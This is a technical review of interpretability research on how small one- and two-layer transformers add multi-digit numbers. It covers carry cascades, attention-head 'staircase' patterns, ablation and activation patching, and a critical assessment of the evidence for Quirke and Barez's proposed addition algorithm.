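# How one- and two-layer transformers add multi-digit numbers

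## The addition task and the parts of a small transformer

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers, and their parameters don't directly show how they arrive at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the algorithm a trained network uses by studying its internal parts. Much of this work uses small networks trained on a single task, and adding whole numbers is a popular choice. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the main reason, which is that researchers can test a proposed explanation of the network because they can compute the right answer to any sum and know in advance which sums are hard. The networks in that paper have about 10 million parameters, and most train in under an hour on one graphics processor.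 A network may still have learned a valid method that differs from any a person would write down, so researchers can't assume that it adds the way people do.

### The task

A question is a string such as 12345+67890=. Each character is one token, the unit in which a transformer reads and writes, so the network receives 12345 as five separate symbols rather than as a quantity. After the equals sign it has to produce 080235, one token at a time. Most of the models write the highest place first, adding a leading zero where needed to make the answer six digits long. Question and answer together take up 18 tokens.

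The set-ups differ. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, worked mainly on five-digit sums and also checked ten- and fifteen-digit ones. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, used three-digit sums with totals below 1000. Quirke and colleagues covered five to fifteen digits and put a plus or minus sign in front of the answer, because some of their models also subtract.

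A network can't answer five-digit addition questions just by memorising the answers. There are 100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion possible questions, and Quirke and Barez trained their model on about 1.8 million of them, fewer than two in ten thousand. It still answered new questions well. Memorisation is harder to rule out for the three-digit task, which has only 500,500 sums, because Kruthoff's models are large relative to that number. Kruthoff repeated the analysis on four-digit sums, where the data outnumber the parameters, and reached the same conclusions.

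### Carries, and why nines matter

Place 0 is the units place, and place numbers increase to the left. D_n and D'_n are the digits of the first and second numbers at place n, and together they form a digit pair. A_n is the digit of the answer at place n. In a five-digit question, the tokens are D_4 to D_0, a plus sign, D'_4 to D'_0, and an equals sign, followed by the answer, A_5 to A_0.

Write c_n for the carry out of place n, which is either 0 or 1. The school method is then a recurrence, a rule that gets each value from the one before it:

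```
c_n = 1 if D_n + D'_n + c_(n-1) ≥ 10, otherwise 0
A_n = (D_n + D'_n + c_(n-1)) mod 10
```

The carry into the units digit is 0. The top digit of the answer is the last carry, so A_5 = c_4 for five-digit numbers.

On its face the recurrence makes every carry depend on everything to its right. In practice most places cut that dependence off. There are 100 possible digit pairs, and they fall into three kinds:

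| Sum of the digit pair | How many of the 100 pairs | Carry out of the place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 45 | always 0 |
| exactly 9 | 10 | same as the carry coming in |
| 10 or more | 45 | always 1 |

A digit pair that sums to 8 or less never produces a carry, because an incoming carry raises the sum to 9 at most. A pair that sums to 10 or more always produces one. A pair that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, so a carry can travel through several places only when the pairs in those places all sum to 9. A carry that travels this way is called a cascade.

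By these counts, the units place produces a carry 45% of the time when the digits are random. Each higher place also produces a carry from its own digits 45% of the time, and it passes on a carry from the place below when its digits sum to nine, which happens 10% of the time. The total rate is therefore 49.5% for the tens, 49.95% for the hundreds, and almost exactly 50% for every place after that. Long cascades are rare because each additional place in the cascade needs digits that sum to nine.

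They also make the task hard for a network that writes the highest digit first. Quirke and colleagues give the example 555+448 = 1003. The hundreds and the tens both sum to nine, so each produces a carry only if it receives one. The units, 5+8, produce a carry that passes through both columns and becomes the leading 1. If the 8 were a 3, the answer would be 0998, which differs in every digit. The network has to write the leading digit immediately after the equals sign, so it must first resolve the whole chain of carries, from the rightmost pair to the leftmost.

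Writing the units digit first would spread this work across the answer digits. Each answer digit would need one digit pair and one carry, and the network could work out that carry from the previous pair and the digit it had just written.

In a random five-digit sum, the first answer digit depends on the units only if all four higher pairs sum to nine, which happens once in 10,000 sums. A training set of 1.8 million random questions would contain about 180 examples. A network can therefore get these cascades wrong and still have a very low average error. Quirke and Barez added extra sums of this type to their training data, as did Quirke and colleagues.

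### The parts of the network

The first step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, called its embedding. The addition models use vectors with a hundred or more entries. The network also needs each token's position, because a 5 in the hundreds place and a 5 in the units place are the same symbol. Many models add a second vector for the position, but Kruthoff's models build the position into the attention step instead.

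From then on, every position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each later component takes that vector as input and adds its output back in. The path that carries the old vector forward unchanged is called a skip connection. Because the residual stream is a sum, a late component can use an early one's output, and a researcher can remove one contribution and leave the others in place.

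Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs, write to the vector at each position. An attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the positions available to it, and outputs a weighted average of information from those positions. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. In the sum 12345+67890=, the units digits 5 and 0 are six tokens apart, so a head has to bring information about them together before the model can add them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The smallest models usually use ReLU as the nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

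Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, write out a one-layer transformer in full. At the position that produces the answer it comes down to four lines, with t for the token and p for the position vector:

```
x0     = W_E t + p
x1     = x0 + (sum of the outputs of the heads)
x2     = x1 + W_out ReLU(W_in x1)
scores = W_U x2
```

The last line gives a score for each possible next token, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. A two-layer model repeats the middle two lines. This matters for carries because heads in the second layer can fetch results that the first layer computed at other positions, whereas heads in a one-layer model can fetch only the raw embeddings. A node is one head, or one MLP layer, at one token position.

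The models are either autoregressive or encoder-only. In an autoregressive model, also called decoder-only, each position has access only to itself and the positions before it. The model produces one token, adds it to the input, and runs again to produce the next. Large language models work this way, as do the models of Quirke and Barez and of Quirke and colleagues. In an encoder-only model, every position has access to every other. Kruthoff's main models are encoder-only. Their input ends in three equals signs, and they output the three answer digits at those positions all at once. No digit is written first, so the difficulty with highest-first order becomes having the carries for all three digits ready within one pass through the layers.

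### How researchers test a claim about a component

Suppose a head seems to bring the hundreds digits together. The most direct way to check whether the model relies on it is ablation, which means replacing the head's output with something uninformative and seeing which sums the model then gets wrong. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the head's average output over many questions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, point out that studies differ a good deal in the replacement they use, and some add random noise instead.

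The choice of replacement matters because a replacement can do damage of its own. Nanda and colleagues ablated parts of a one-layer model that adds two numbers modulo 113. Before ablation, the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer) was about 0.0000002. Zeroing the skip connection around the MLP left every answer correct, so the model hardly needs that connection. Zeroing the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3. Blind guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of only 4.7, so the damaged model was confidently wrong. The heads clearly matter, but the size of the increase is little evidence of what they compute. *how to think about activation patching*, a practical guide on the forum LessWrong, warns that an ablation can ruin performance either because it removes the mechanism of interest or because it gives the rest of the network inputs unlike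 those in its training.

Activation patching avoids part of the problem by using a replacement from a real run. For example, one can run the model on 555+448 and 555+443, copy the output of one node from the first run into the second, and look at the answer. If the leading digit flips from 0 to 1, that node's output contains information about the carry that the model uses. If nothing changes, either the node is irrelevant to the carry or another node supplies the same information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) calls it a standard technique with many variants and little consensus on how to apply it, so two patching results may not be directly comparable.

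Two other tools analyse the model's internal vectors without changing them. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a large set of vectors, such as one head's outputs on thousands of sums, and finds the few directions along which they differ most. A researcher can then plot the vectors in two dimensions and colour each point by a property of its sum. If the sums that carry and the sums that don't form separate clusters, the head's output distinguishes them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen value, such as the carry, from the vectors. High accuracy means that the vectors contain the value in an easily readable form. Neither tool shows that the model uses this information, so a researcher has to test that with ablation or patching.

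All four give much clearer results when the test sums are sorted by type. A component that only passes a carry through a nine affects a small share of random sums, so ablating it barely changes the average. Kruthoff therefore scores the models separately on five classes of sum, based on where carries arise and whether one has to pass through a nine.

### Where the question came from

Interest in how these models add began with a side experiment in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022). The paper was mainly about grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Its main example was a network that added numbers modulo 113 by turning them into rotations around a circle. Nanda and Lieberum also trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition and noticed that its loss fell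 in a series of bumps. When they split the loss by answer digit, each of the six digits showed a sudden drop at a different time. A fifteen-digit model had sixteen such drops. The order varied between training runs, although the two leading digits tended to come first. In the run that Nanda and colleagues later published, the leading digit began to improve around training step 150 and the next one around step 270.

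Separate drops suggest that the model uses a separate circuit, or set of components, for each digit, but Nanda and Lieberum did not identify these circuits. They had one preliminary sign that the model used a variant of the rotation method. The order of learning puzzled them, because the units digit never depends on a carry and so ought to be the easiest.

The table of digit pairs suggests a likely answer. The leading digit is always 0 or 1, and the highest digit pair determines it in 90 cases out of 100. Guessing gets half of the remaining ten right, so a crude rule that uses only this pair scores about 95%. The units digit has ten possible values and no similar shortcut.

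The first attempt at an explanation was a hackathon report, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023). Quirke proposed that the model learns three basic subtasks for each digit pair: digit sum, the sum modulo 10, ignoring carries; make-carry, whether the pair alone reaches 10; and sum-is-nine, whether the pair sums to exactly 9. Two compound subtasks use these results to add a carry from the next lower place and to pass a carry through a nine. Quirke estimated that, above the units place, the digit sum alone gets an answer digit right 50% of the time, handling carries from the next lower place adds 45 percentage points, and handling carries passed through nines adds the last 5.

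Those figures follow from the recurrence. The digit sum is right whenever no carry comes in, which is about half the time. Adding make-carry from the next place down corrects the rest, except when that place sums to nine and itself receives a carry, which happens in a tenth of half the cases, or 5%. For the tens digit, the digit sum is right 55% of the time and make-carry covers the rest, because the units never receive a carry. Any network that adds correctly has to handle these same cases somehow, so the figures describe addition itself and are not evidence that a particular network divides the work in this way.

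Quirke's account of the learning order was weaker. Quirke took the first token of the answer to be the units digit and attributed its early drop in loss to the absence of carries, but Nanda and Lieberum had stated in a footnote that the first token is the leading digit. Quirke also explained the fifteen-digit model's sixteen drops as one shared drop for the digit sum plus fifteen for carries. The simpler explanation is that the answer to a fifteen-digit addition has sixteen digits.

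The report proposed ways to check the subtasks. One was to feed the model sums such as 33333+88888, in which every pair of digits carries, find the neurons that respond most strongly, set them to zero and see whether the carries disappear. Quirke ran none of these experiments, for lack of time and experience with the tools. The report's explanation of the learning order was faulty, but Quirke and Barez used its list of subtasks, under slightly different names, as the framework for their ablations of a one-layer model.

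## Attention heads that bring together digits of the same place

Digit sum, make-carry and sum-is-nine all take a digit pair as input, so a model has to get D_n and D'_n into the same vector before it can compute any of them. The attention heads do this. Their weights are easy to plot as an attention map, which is a grid with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. The shade of each square gives the weight.

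### How a head selects positions and copies from them

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at position j together determine how much weight i gives to j. The value at j is the content that j passes on. With x_i for the vector at position i and d for the length of a query:

```
score(i, j)  = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d
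weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all available m)
output(i)    = sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_O W_V x_j
```

The matrix W_O converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. At the equals sign of a five-digit question, a head can attend to 12 positions, including the equals sign itself. If two keys score 5 and the other ten score 0, those two each get 48% of the attention weight and the other ten share 3%. A moderate difference in score is therefore enough to make a head concentrate on two tokens.

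W_Q and W_K affect only where a head gets its information, and W_V and W_O affect only what it writes. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of small models that retrieve assigned variables and add their values, calls the first two matrices the query-key circuit and the last two the output-value circuit. An attention map shows only the result of the query-key circuit, so it doesn't show what the head writes.

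### Why position matters more than the digit

If the tokens of a five-digit question are counted from 0, D_n is always at position 4 − n and D'_n at position 10 − n, whatever the digits are. The digits' values can't be used to pair them, because a 7 can appear in any place and be paired with any digit. A head that pairs digits of the same place therefore has to get its attention scores mainly from the part of the vector that encodes position.

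*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer without positional information can't fully solve addition. For example, the questions 12+34= and 21+34= contain the same tokens in a different order. Without positions, a head at the equals sign gives each token the same weight in both questions, so its output is the same. The model therefore gives both questions the same answer, although the right answers are 46 and 55.

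To make pairing easy, Cho and colleagues also gave digits of the same place a shared position number, so that a single rule, matching position numbers, finds the right pair at every place. One-layer models with four heads, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, got more than 95% of 200-digit sums right when writing the answer from the units up. Models with ordinary position encodings could not handle sums nearly as long. This is good evidence that pairing is a large part of what makes longer sums hard for these models.

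Most addition models get no such help, but they need little when the numbers have a fixed length. Kruthoff's models use rotary position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. In a three-digit question, these distances are the same for every place: D'_n comes four tokens after D_n, and the position where the model outputs A_n comes three tokens after D'_n. Successive rows of the attention map therefore put their weight on successive columns, and the dark squares form a descending diagonal called the staircase pattern. Some of the adders with fewer than a hundred parameters compute their attention weights from position alone.

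### Adding by averaging

Suppose that a head puts half its weight on each digit of a pair. Its output is the average of two vectors. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the general case as

```
output = α A + (1 − α) B
```

where A and B are the vectors that the head copies from the two digits and α is the share of weight on the first. They leave out the position vectors.

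An average is half a sum, so the head has in a sense added the pair, but it has added vectors rather than numbers. As a made-up example, suppose the vector for digit d is (d, d²). The pair 2 and 1 gives the average of (2, 4) and (1, 1), which is (1.5, 2.5), while the pair 3 and 0 gives (1.5, 4.5). The first entry is half of 3 both times, but the second entry differs. Kruthoff calls this addition "naive" because it distinguishes 2+1 from 3+0, which the rest of the model has to correct for.

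Equal attention weights discard the order of the two digits. The average is the same for 2+1 as for 1+2, so the 100 possible digit pairs produce only 55 distinct vectors, which later components have to map to the ten possible sums modulo 10. Unequal weights preserve the order, so later components have to handle all 100 pairs.

A head can get the same effect by copying only one digit. At the position of D'_n, the residual stream already contains the embedding of D'_n. If the head puts all its weight on D_n, it writes a copy of that digit into the stream, and the skip connection adds the two:

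```
new vector at D'_n = x(D'_n) + W_O W_V x(D_n)
```

Kruthoff found this arrangement in the first layer of two-layer encoder-only models, where the digits of each number attend to their partners in the other number. Attention alone only copies information. Removing the skip connection's contribution cut accuracy from 100% to an average of 13% over six runs, with a spread of 10 points. That average is close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random. The result fits the idea that attention and the skip connection together add the digits. The test is not very specific, though, because removing the skip connection also removes everything else the residual stream carried to later components.

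### A sudden change during training

When a one-layer model learns the staircase, the change is visible in its training curves. Kruthoff trained one-layer models with two heads on 30% of the three-digit sums. The loss improved slowly at first. Then the attention at the tens and units positions of the answer abruptly formed a staircase, and loss and accuracy improved sharply at the same moment. The two heads could change at different times, each with its own drop in loss. All six runs showed the transition, and so did six more with less training data and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Kruthoff distinguishes this transition from grokking. Two-layer models learn the staircase so early that their training curves show no comparable change.

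It makes sense that the loss falls at this point, because later parts of the model cannot compute a digit sum until the head attends to the right pair of digits. Once it does, the model can do better on every sum in the training data. It is less clear whether the attention itself has to change suddenly. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) measured what share of a model's attention fell on the correct positions during training. Their main task was simpler than addition. The model received a list of numbers and had to output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved while the share of correctly placed attention rose steadily. The sudden drop in loss came only after this gradual change.

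Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.2 and 0.5 lengthened it. Starting a new model with the embeddings and attention matrices of a trained one removed the plateau almost entirely, but starting it with the trained MLP did not help much. So for this task, the model takes longer to learn where to attend than to learn the arithmetic that follows.

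They report similar training curves for sums of numbers with up to four digits, and the trained model attends to the relevant digits and, less strongly, to the preceding ones. The interventions, however, are on the simpler task, in models with linear attention, which omits the exponentials in the formula above. Kruthoff checked that the attention pattern changed suddenly in the three-digit models. Both findings can be right for their own models, but I wouldn't read either as a general law.

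### The two-step route in decoder-only models

In an encoder-only model, D_n and D'_n can attend to each other, but in a decoder-only model, D'_n can attend to D_n and not the reverse. Kruthoff trained two-layer decoder-only models on the same three-digit sums and found that they bring the digits together in two steps.

In the first layer, each digit of the second number attends to the digit of the same place in the first number, and the skip connection combines the two, so the position of D'_n holds information about both digits. In the second layer, the position that predicts A_n attends to D'_n to retrieve this information. Because each position predicts the next token, the staircase in this layer's attention map sits one row higher than in the encoder-only maps. One second-layer head retrieves the pair for the current place, and the other retrieves the information needed to determine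 the carry. Ablating the head for the current pair cut accuracy on sums with carries to 34%, so the model depends on this second step.

The two-step route needs two layers. In a one-layer model, a head at an answer position can fetch only raw embeddings, so it has to collect both digits itself when the model predicts the answer digit. Quirke and Barez ablated the first 11 positions of their one-layer model, found no effect on the answers, and concluded that the model postpones work it could have started earlier. The architecture guarantees that result, because a one-layer model has no later layer that could use what it computes at early positions.

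### The double staircase

Quirke and Barez's model pairs digits only from the equals sign onwards. At each step, a head splits its attention between the two digits of one pair, then moves one place to the right for the next step. The attention map shows two parallel diagonals, one across each number, which Quirke and Barez call a double staircase.

The model has three heads, offset from one another by one token. Take 12345+67890 = 080235 at the step that produces A_3, the second 0 of the answer. One head attends to the thousands digits, 2 and 7, another to the hundreds, 3 and 8, and the third to the tens, 4 and 9. The MLP at that position receives information about all three pairs. Producing the 0 requires at least two of them, because 2+7 is 9 and the carry from 3+8 makes it 10. One step later, each head has moved one place to the right, so 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 0 are available for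 A_2. All three heads therefore attend to each pair in the middle of the number, one step after another. The first and last answer digits use slight variations of this scheme.

Three adjacent pairs are enough to determine an answer digit unless the two lower pairs both sum to nine, in which case the carry depends on a pair further to the right. A model that could use only these three pairs at each step would get at most about 99% of random five-digit sums completely right. Quirke and colleagues put the one-layer model's accuracy at 99%, close to this limit.

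Quirke and Barez found the same double staircase, with steps three squares wide, in models trained on 5-, 10- and 15-digit sums. Models for longer sums took longer to train. After the same number of training steps, the loss was 0.009 for five digits, 0.011 for ten and 0.031 for fifteen. Another five-digit model, with a different random seed and optimiser and a plus sign in front of the answer, also had heads that each attended to one pair and together covered three pairs per step.

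### Two, three or four heads

The number of heads matters more than the number of digits. Quirke and Barez compared models with two, three and four heads. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues trained similar one-layer models and measured their accuracy on 10,000 random sums.

| Heads | Accuracy in Qiu and colleagues | Attention in Quirke and Barez |
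|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | not tested |
| 2 | 98.7% | one head covers several digit pairs at once |
| 3 | 99.9% | each head has its own pair, with no overlap |
| 4 | 100% | two heads follow the same staircase |

With three heads, ablating any one of them raised the loss. With four, ablating either of the two overlapping heads also raised it, and Quirke and Barez suggest that these two heads split a single task.

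The one-head result shows that a head isn't limited to one pair of digits per step. If it were, the model would have no information about carries from lower places and would get most answer digits above the units right only about half the time. To reach 89.1%, the head has to blend several pairs into one average. Unequal weights would make this possible. For 12345+67890, if the head gave the thousands pair ten times the weight of the hundreds pair, its output could be proportional to 10 × (2+7) + (3+8) = 101, and the tens digit of 101 is the correct A_3. Neither paper shows that a model does this. The three-head model of Qiu and colleagues may also blend pairs, since 99.9%, if it counts whole answers, is higher than a model limited to three pairs per step could reach.

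Both groups chose to analyse models with three heads because that number gave the clearest separation. This is a sensible way to find a model that people can interpret, but the arrangement of one pair per head describes the models they selected. A one-layer adder with a different number of heads can work well without it.

### Cleaner maps under a sparsity penalty

Another way to get a readable attention map is to train the model to produce one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained two four-layer models with one head per layer on two-digit sums. One was a standard transformer. In the other, every connection between two positions had a gate that was either open or shut, and training penalised the expected number of open gates.

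Both models predicted the sums correctly. The standard model spread its attention over many positions in every layer, with no obvious pairing of digits. In the sparse model, each answer digit attended in the first layer to the corresponding digits of the two numbers. Its second layer attended to carry information only in the sums that needed it.

The comparison mainly shows that a transformer can add correctly without a recognisable staircase in its attention map, so the absence of a clean map doesn't mean that the model fails to combine the right digits. The sparse map also doesn't show how the standard model adds, because the penalty can lead training to a different solution. When Draye and colleagues applied a similar penalty to the language model GPT-2, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. Their evidence on addition consists of example maps from one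 small experiment, and they caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

### What an attention map leaves out

Even a perfect staircase shows only which digits a head brings together, not what the model computes from them, so a reader with only the attention maps could easily mistake a multiplication model for an addition model. In the multiplication model of Bai and colleagues, first-layer heads also split their attention between one digit from each number and output a weighted average of the two digits' vectors, but the model uses these averages to obtain products. Qiu and colleagues found three heads that attend one token apart in a model that multiplies a long number by a single digit.

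The same limitation applies to models that do add. Kruthoff's one-layer and two-layer models both have staircase attention patterns, but only the two-layer models reach perfect accuracy. In the one-layer models, PCA never separated the sums that needed a carried 1 from those that didn't, so these models lacked a clean representation of the carry even though the digits were in the right place.

Two heads with identical attention maps can also write different outputs, since W_V and W_O don't appear in the map. One head could pass on enough information to determine the digit sum, and the other only whether the pair reaches 10. Quirke and Barez acknowledge that their maps don't show what each head calculates or how the model combines the results. Quirke and colleagues therefore use attention only as a first filter. A node is a candidate for a subtask only if it attends to the relevant digits,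 and they then ablate it to check whether the predicted errors appear.

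## The one-layer model: digit sum, make-carry and sum-is-nine

The double staircase shows that the one-layer model collects three neighbouring digit pairs for each answer digit, but not what it does with them. Quirke and Barez proposed an algorithm to explain this. They worked out what any correct method of addition has to compute, then looked for signs of each step in the trained model. Their algorithm gets most sums right but fails on long cascades, as the model does.

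### The subtasks

The three base subtasks, familiar from Quirke's hackathon report, each use a single digit pair:

| Subtask | Name in the paper | Value at place n | For 4+5 | For 7+8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit sum | Base Add (BA) | (D_n + D'_n) mod 10 | 9 | 5 |
| make-carry | Make Carry 1 (MC1) | yes if D_n + D'_n ≥ 10 | no | yes |
| sum-is-nine | Make Sum 9 (MS9) | yes if D_n + D'_n = 9 | yes | no |

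The condition for sum-is-nine is D_n + D'_n = 9. The preprint misprints the 9 as 0. Quirke and Barez give 9 in the version they published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and the rest of the algorithm only works with 9.

The two compound subtasks turn these values into an answer digit. Use-carry (UC1) adds 1 to the digit sum at place n if the pair at place n − 1 makes a carry. Use-sum-9 (US9) adds 1 if the pair at place n − 1 sums to nine and the pair at place n − 2 makes a carry. They never both apply, because a pair that sums to nine can't also sum to ten or more.

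Use-sum-9 passes a carry through a single digit position whose sum is nine. A model would have to apply the step repeatedly, from lower places to higher ones, to pass a carry through several such positions in a row, but this model writes its answer from the highest place to the lowest.

### How the model produces A_3

Take 12345+67890 = 080235 again, at the step that produces A_3, the second 0. Each head has its own pair and, according to Quirke and Barez, its own subtask:

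| Pair the head attends to | Subtask | Possible values | In this sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| place 3 | digit sum | 10 | 2+7 gives 9 |
| place 2 | make-carry or sum-is-nine | 3 (carry, nine, neither) | 3+8 gives a carry |
| place 1 | make-carry | 2 | 4+9 gives a carry |

The MLP combines the three values. The digit sum is 9 and the pair below makes a carry, so A_3 is 0. The carry from place 1 would matter only if the pair at place 2 summed to nine.

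Each digit pair changes roles as the heads step to the right. At the A_3 step, the pair at place 1 may supply a carry through a nine. At the A_2 step it is the pair directly below, and at the A_1 step it supplies the digit sum. A_1 depends on only two pairs, and A_0 on the units pair alone.

How the model computes A_5 and A_4 is less clear. The A_3 method would also work for A_4, but A_4 trains faster and reaches a lower loss than the digits below it. Quirke and Barez assume that the model has a better method for the leading digits, but they did not work out its details. They attribute part of the difference to the absence of cascades at the top place, but A_4 can depend on a cascade. In 09905+00095 = 010000, the carry reaches A_4 through three pairs that sum to nine. Quirke and Barez also cite the heads' activity at the equals sign, where the model predicts A_5, as extra computation for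 A_4. In a one-layer model, though, that step can pass only the token A_5 to the next one. That token could help a little because it is the carry out of place 4. If the top pair sums to nine, A_4 must be 0 when A_5 is 1 and 9 when A_5 is 0.

### The lookup that nobody tested

Quirke and Barez describe the MLP as a lookup table that has memorised the right answer digit for each of the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations the heads can supply. They argue that the MLP is large enough to store 60 entries without interference, but acknowledge that they have no experimental proof that it works this way, and list a detailed ablation of the MLP as future work. The summary that accompanies their code, Quirke and Barez (2024), *Official Repository for Understanding Integer Addition in Transformers*, includes the 60 combinations without that caveat.

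The count of 60 describes the task, and the network may not divide the work this way. The task needs only 20 cases, ten digit sums each with or without a carry, because the values from places 2 and 1 matter only through whether they imply a carry.

A head also cannot calculate its subtask alone if its attention weights depend only on position. Its output for a pair of digits is then f(D_n) + g(D'_n), the sum of a vector that depends on one digit and a vector that depends on the other. Any function of this form gives the same total for 5+5 and 0+0 as for 5+0 and 0+5. Make-carry does not have this form, because it gives 1 + 0 for the first two pairs and 0 + 0 for the other two. Digit sum fails the same check, and sum-is-nine fails it when 4+5 replaces 5+5 and 4+0 replaces 5+0. So unless the attention weights change with the digits, the heads can only supply information about each digit separately,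 and the nonlinear step in the MLP has to compute whether a pair reaches ten.

If each head passes on the plain sum of its pair, from 0 to 18, the MLP has to map 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 possible combinations to ten answers, instead of 60.

Activation patching could distinguish these possibilities. The pairs 5+5 and 8+9 both make a carry, so a head that calculates make-carry or sum-is-nine should write the same thing for both. If it writes something different, it is passing on more than the three-way value. The final output alone can't show which is happening, because the MLP's answer would have to be the same in both cases.

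### The algorithm on two sums

Quirke and Barez give the algorithm as pseudocode, which shortens to this:

```
for each place n, from the highest to the units:
    carry = 0
    if D_(n-1) + D'_(n-1) ≥ 10:
        carry = 1
    if D_(n-1) + D'_(n-1) = 9 and D_(n-2) + D'_(n-2) ≥ 10:
        carry = 1
    A_n = (D_n + D'_n + carry) mod 10
```

Pairs below the units place count as 0+0. The loop computes each answer digit from scratch, using nothing from earlier passes. The paper's version runs only over the places of the question, so it never produces the leading digit A_5. Adding a pair 0+0 at place 5 corrects this omission.

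For 00045+00055, the units pair is 5+5 = 10 and the tens pair is 4+5 = 9. For 00445+00555, the hundreds pair also sums to nine. The loop produces these digits:

| Answer digit | 00045+00055: carry added | Result | Correct | 00445+00555: carry added | Result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| A_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
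| A_0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 45+55, A_2 gets its carry from the last condition in the loop. The tens digits sum to nine and the units digits make a carry, so the algorithm adds 1 to A_2 and the answer is 100.

In 445+555, A_3 also needs a carry but doesn't get one. The hundreds pair sums to nine, so the algorithm checks whether the tens pair reaches ten. The tens pair also sums to nine, and the algorithm doesn't check the units, where the carry that should pass through both pairs starts. All the other digits are right, so the answer comes out as 0 instead of 1000.

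The trained model behaves the same way. Quirke and Barez found a low loss on sums such as 45+55 and a high loss on sums such as 445+555. They had predicted this weakness from their analysis, which counts in favour of the algorithm. But any model that uses only three pairs per step would fail on these sums, whatever it computes from the pairs, so the result is good evidence for the width of the window and weaker evidence for the subtasks.

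### What the ablations establish

Quirke and Barez first ablated one row, or token position, at a time. Because the normal loss was low, they used 0.08 as the threshold for an effect. Ablating any of rows 0 to 10, or row 17, left the loss at 0.070. They then repeated the experiment on more than 100 hand-made questions and 64 random ones, and recorded which digits came out wrong. The hand-made questions cover every subtask at every place and include long cascades such as 81818+18182.

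| Row ablated | Digit predicted there | Loss | Answers with only that digit wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (the equals sign) | A_5 | 0.322 | 47 |
| 12 | A_4 | 0.497 | 97 |
| 13 | A_3 | 0.604 | 85 |
| 14 | A_2 | 0.921 | 72 |
| 15 | A_1 | 1.181 | 74 |
| 16 | A_0 | 1.021 | 82 |

In every row, the next most common pattern of errors was less than a sixth as frequent. Quirke and Barez conclude that the model calculates the answer in rows 11 to 16, one digit in each row.

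A one-layer adder with a completely different algorithm would give much the same table, because the architecture almost guarantees these results. It also guarantees that the early rows don't matter. Row 17 holds the last token of the answer, after which the model has nothing left to predict.

By the time the model reaches row 16, it has written every digit except the units, so ablating that row can't cause errors in the other digits. Yet for row 16, Quirke and Barez list 11 answers with A_3 wrong, 4 with A_4 wrong and 4 with A_5 wrong, and none with A_2 or A_1 wrong. The intact model must make these errors too. A_3, A_4 and A_5 are also the only digits that the pseudocode can get wrong, because three pairs are always enough for the lower digits.

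Next they ablated the heads one at a time on questions that need no carries. The main text gives a normal loss of 0.05. Removing either of the heads responsible for the lower pairs raised it to 0.08, and removing the digit-sum head raised it to 3.7. The appendix instead gives losses of 0.016 without head 0, 4.712 without head 1 and 0.062 without head 2.

The main text calls the crucial head the third one, while the appendix calls it head 1. This may only be a difference in numbering, since the main text seems to count the heads in the order they reach a given pair, and the digit-sum head reaches it last. But the losses also differ, and one of the damaged models in the appendix has a lower loss than the undamaged model in the main text. The figures probably come from different runs or different sets of questions. In both accounts, one head matters enormously for these questions and two hardly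 matter.

That head clearly supplies the digits of the current pair, but it is unclear whether it supplies their sum. Giving all ten digits equal probability produces a loss of 2.3, so a loss of 3.7 or 4.7 means that the damaged model is confidently wrong, as it would be after losing the two digits in any form. On questions without carries, the other two heads should be nearly useless under almost any algorithm.

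Ablating heads in the right rows showed a more specific match to the algorithm. A_0 depends on one head, A_1 on two, and each of the higher digits on all three. The architecture doesn't force this pattern, but one would expect it if each head supplies one pair and the model uses only the pairs it needs.

### A second training run

The map comes from the five-digit model that Quirke and Barez retrained with a different seed and optimiser. They report the same pattern for the original model. The retrained model also succeeded when a carry passed through one nine and failed on longer cascades.

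Here an automated search tested the subtasks more directly. It looked for nodes that attended to the expected pair and whose ablation caused the errors expected for digit sum, make-carry or use-sum-9. It found nodes for all three subtasks but did not identify the purpose of some nodes. This is better evidence than the loss figures from the original model because the test depends on the kind of error, not just its size.

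Quirke and Barez conclude that transformers trained on addition converge on one algorithm. Two five-digit models and similar attention maps at ten and fifteen digits are weak evidence for such a general claim.

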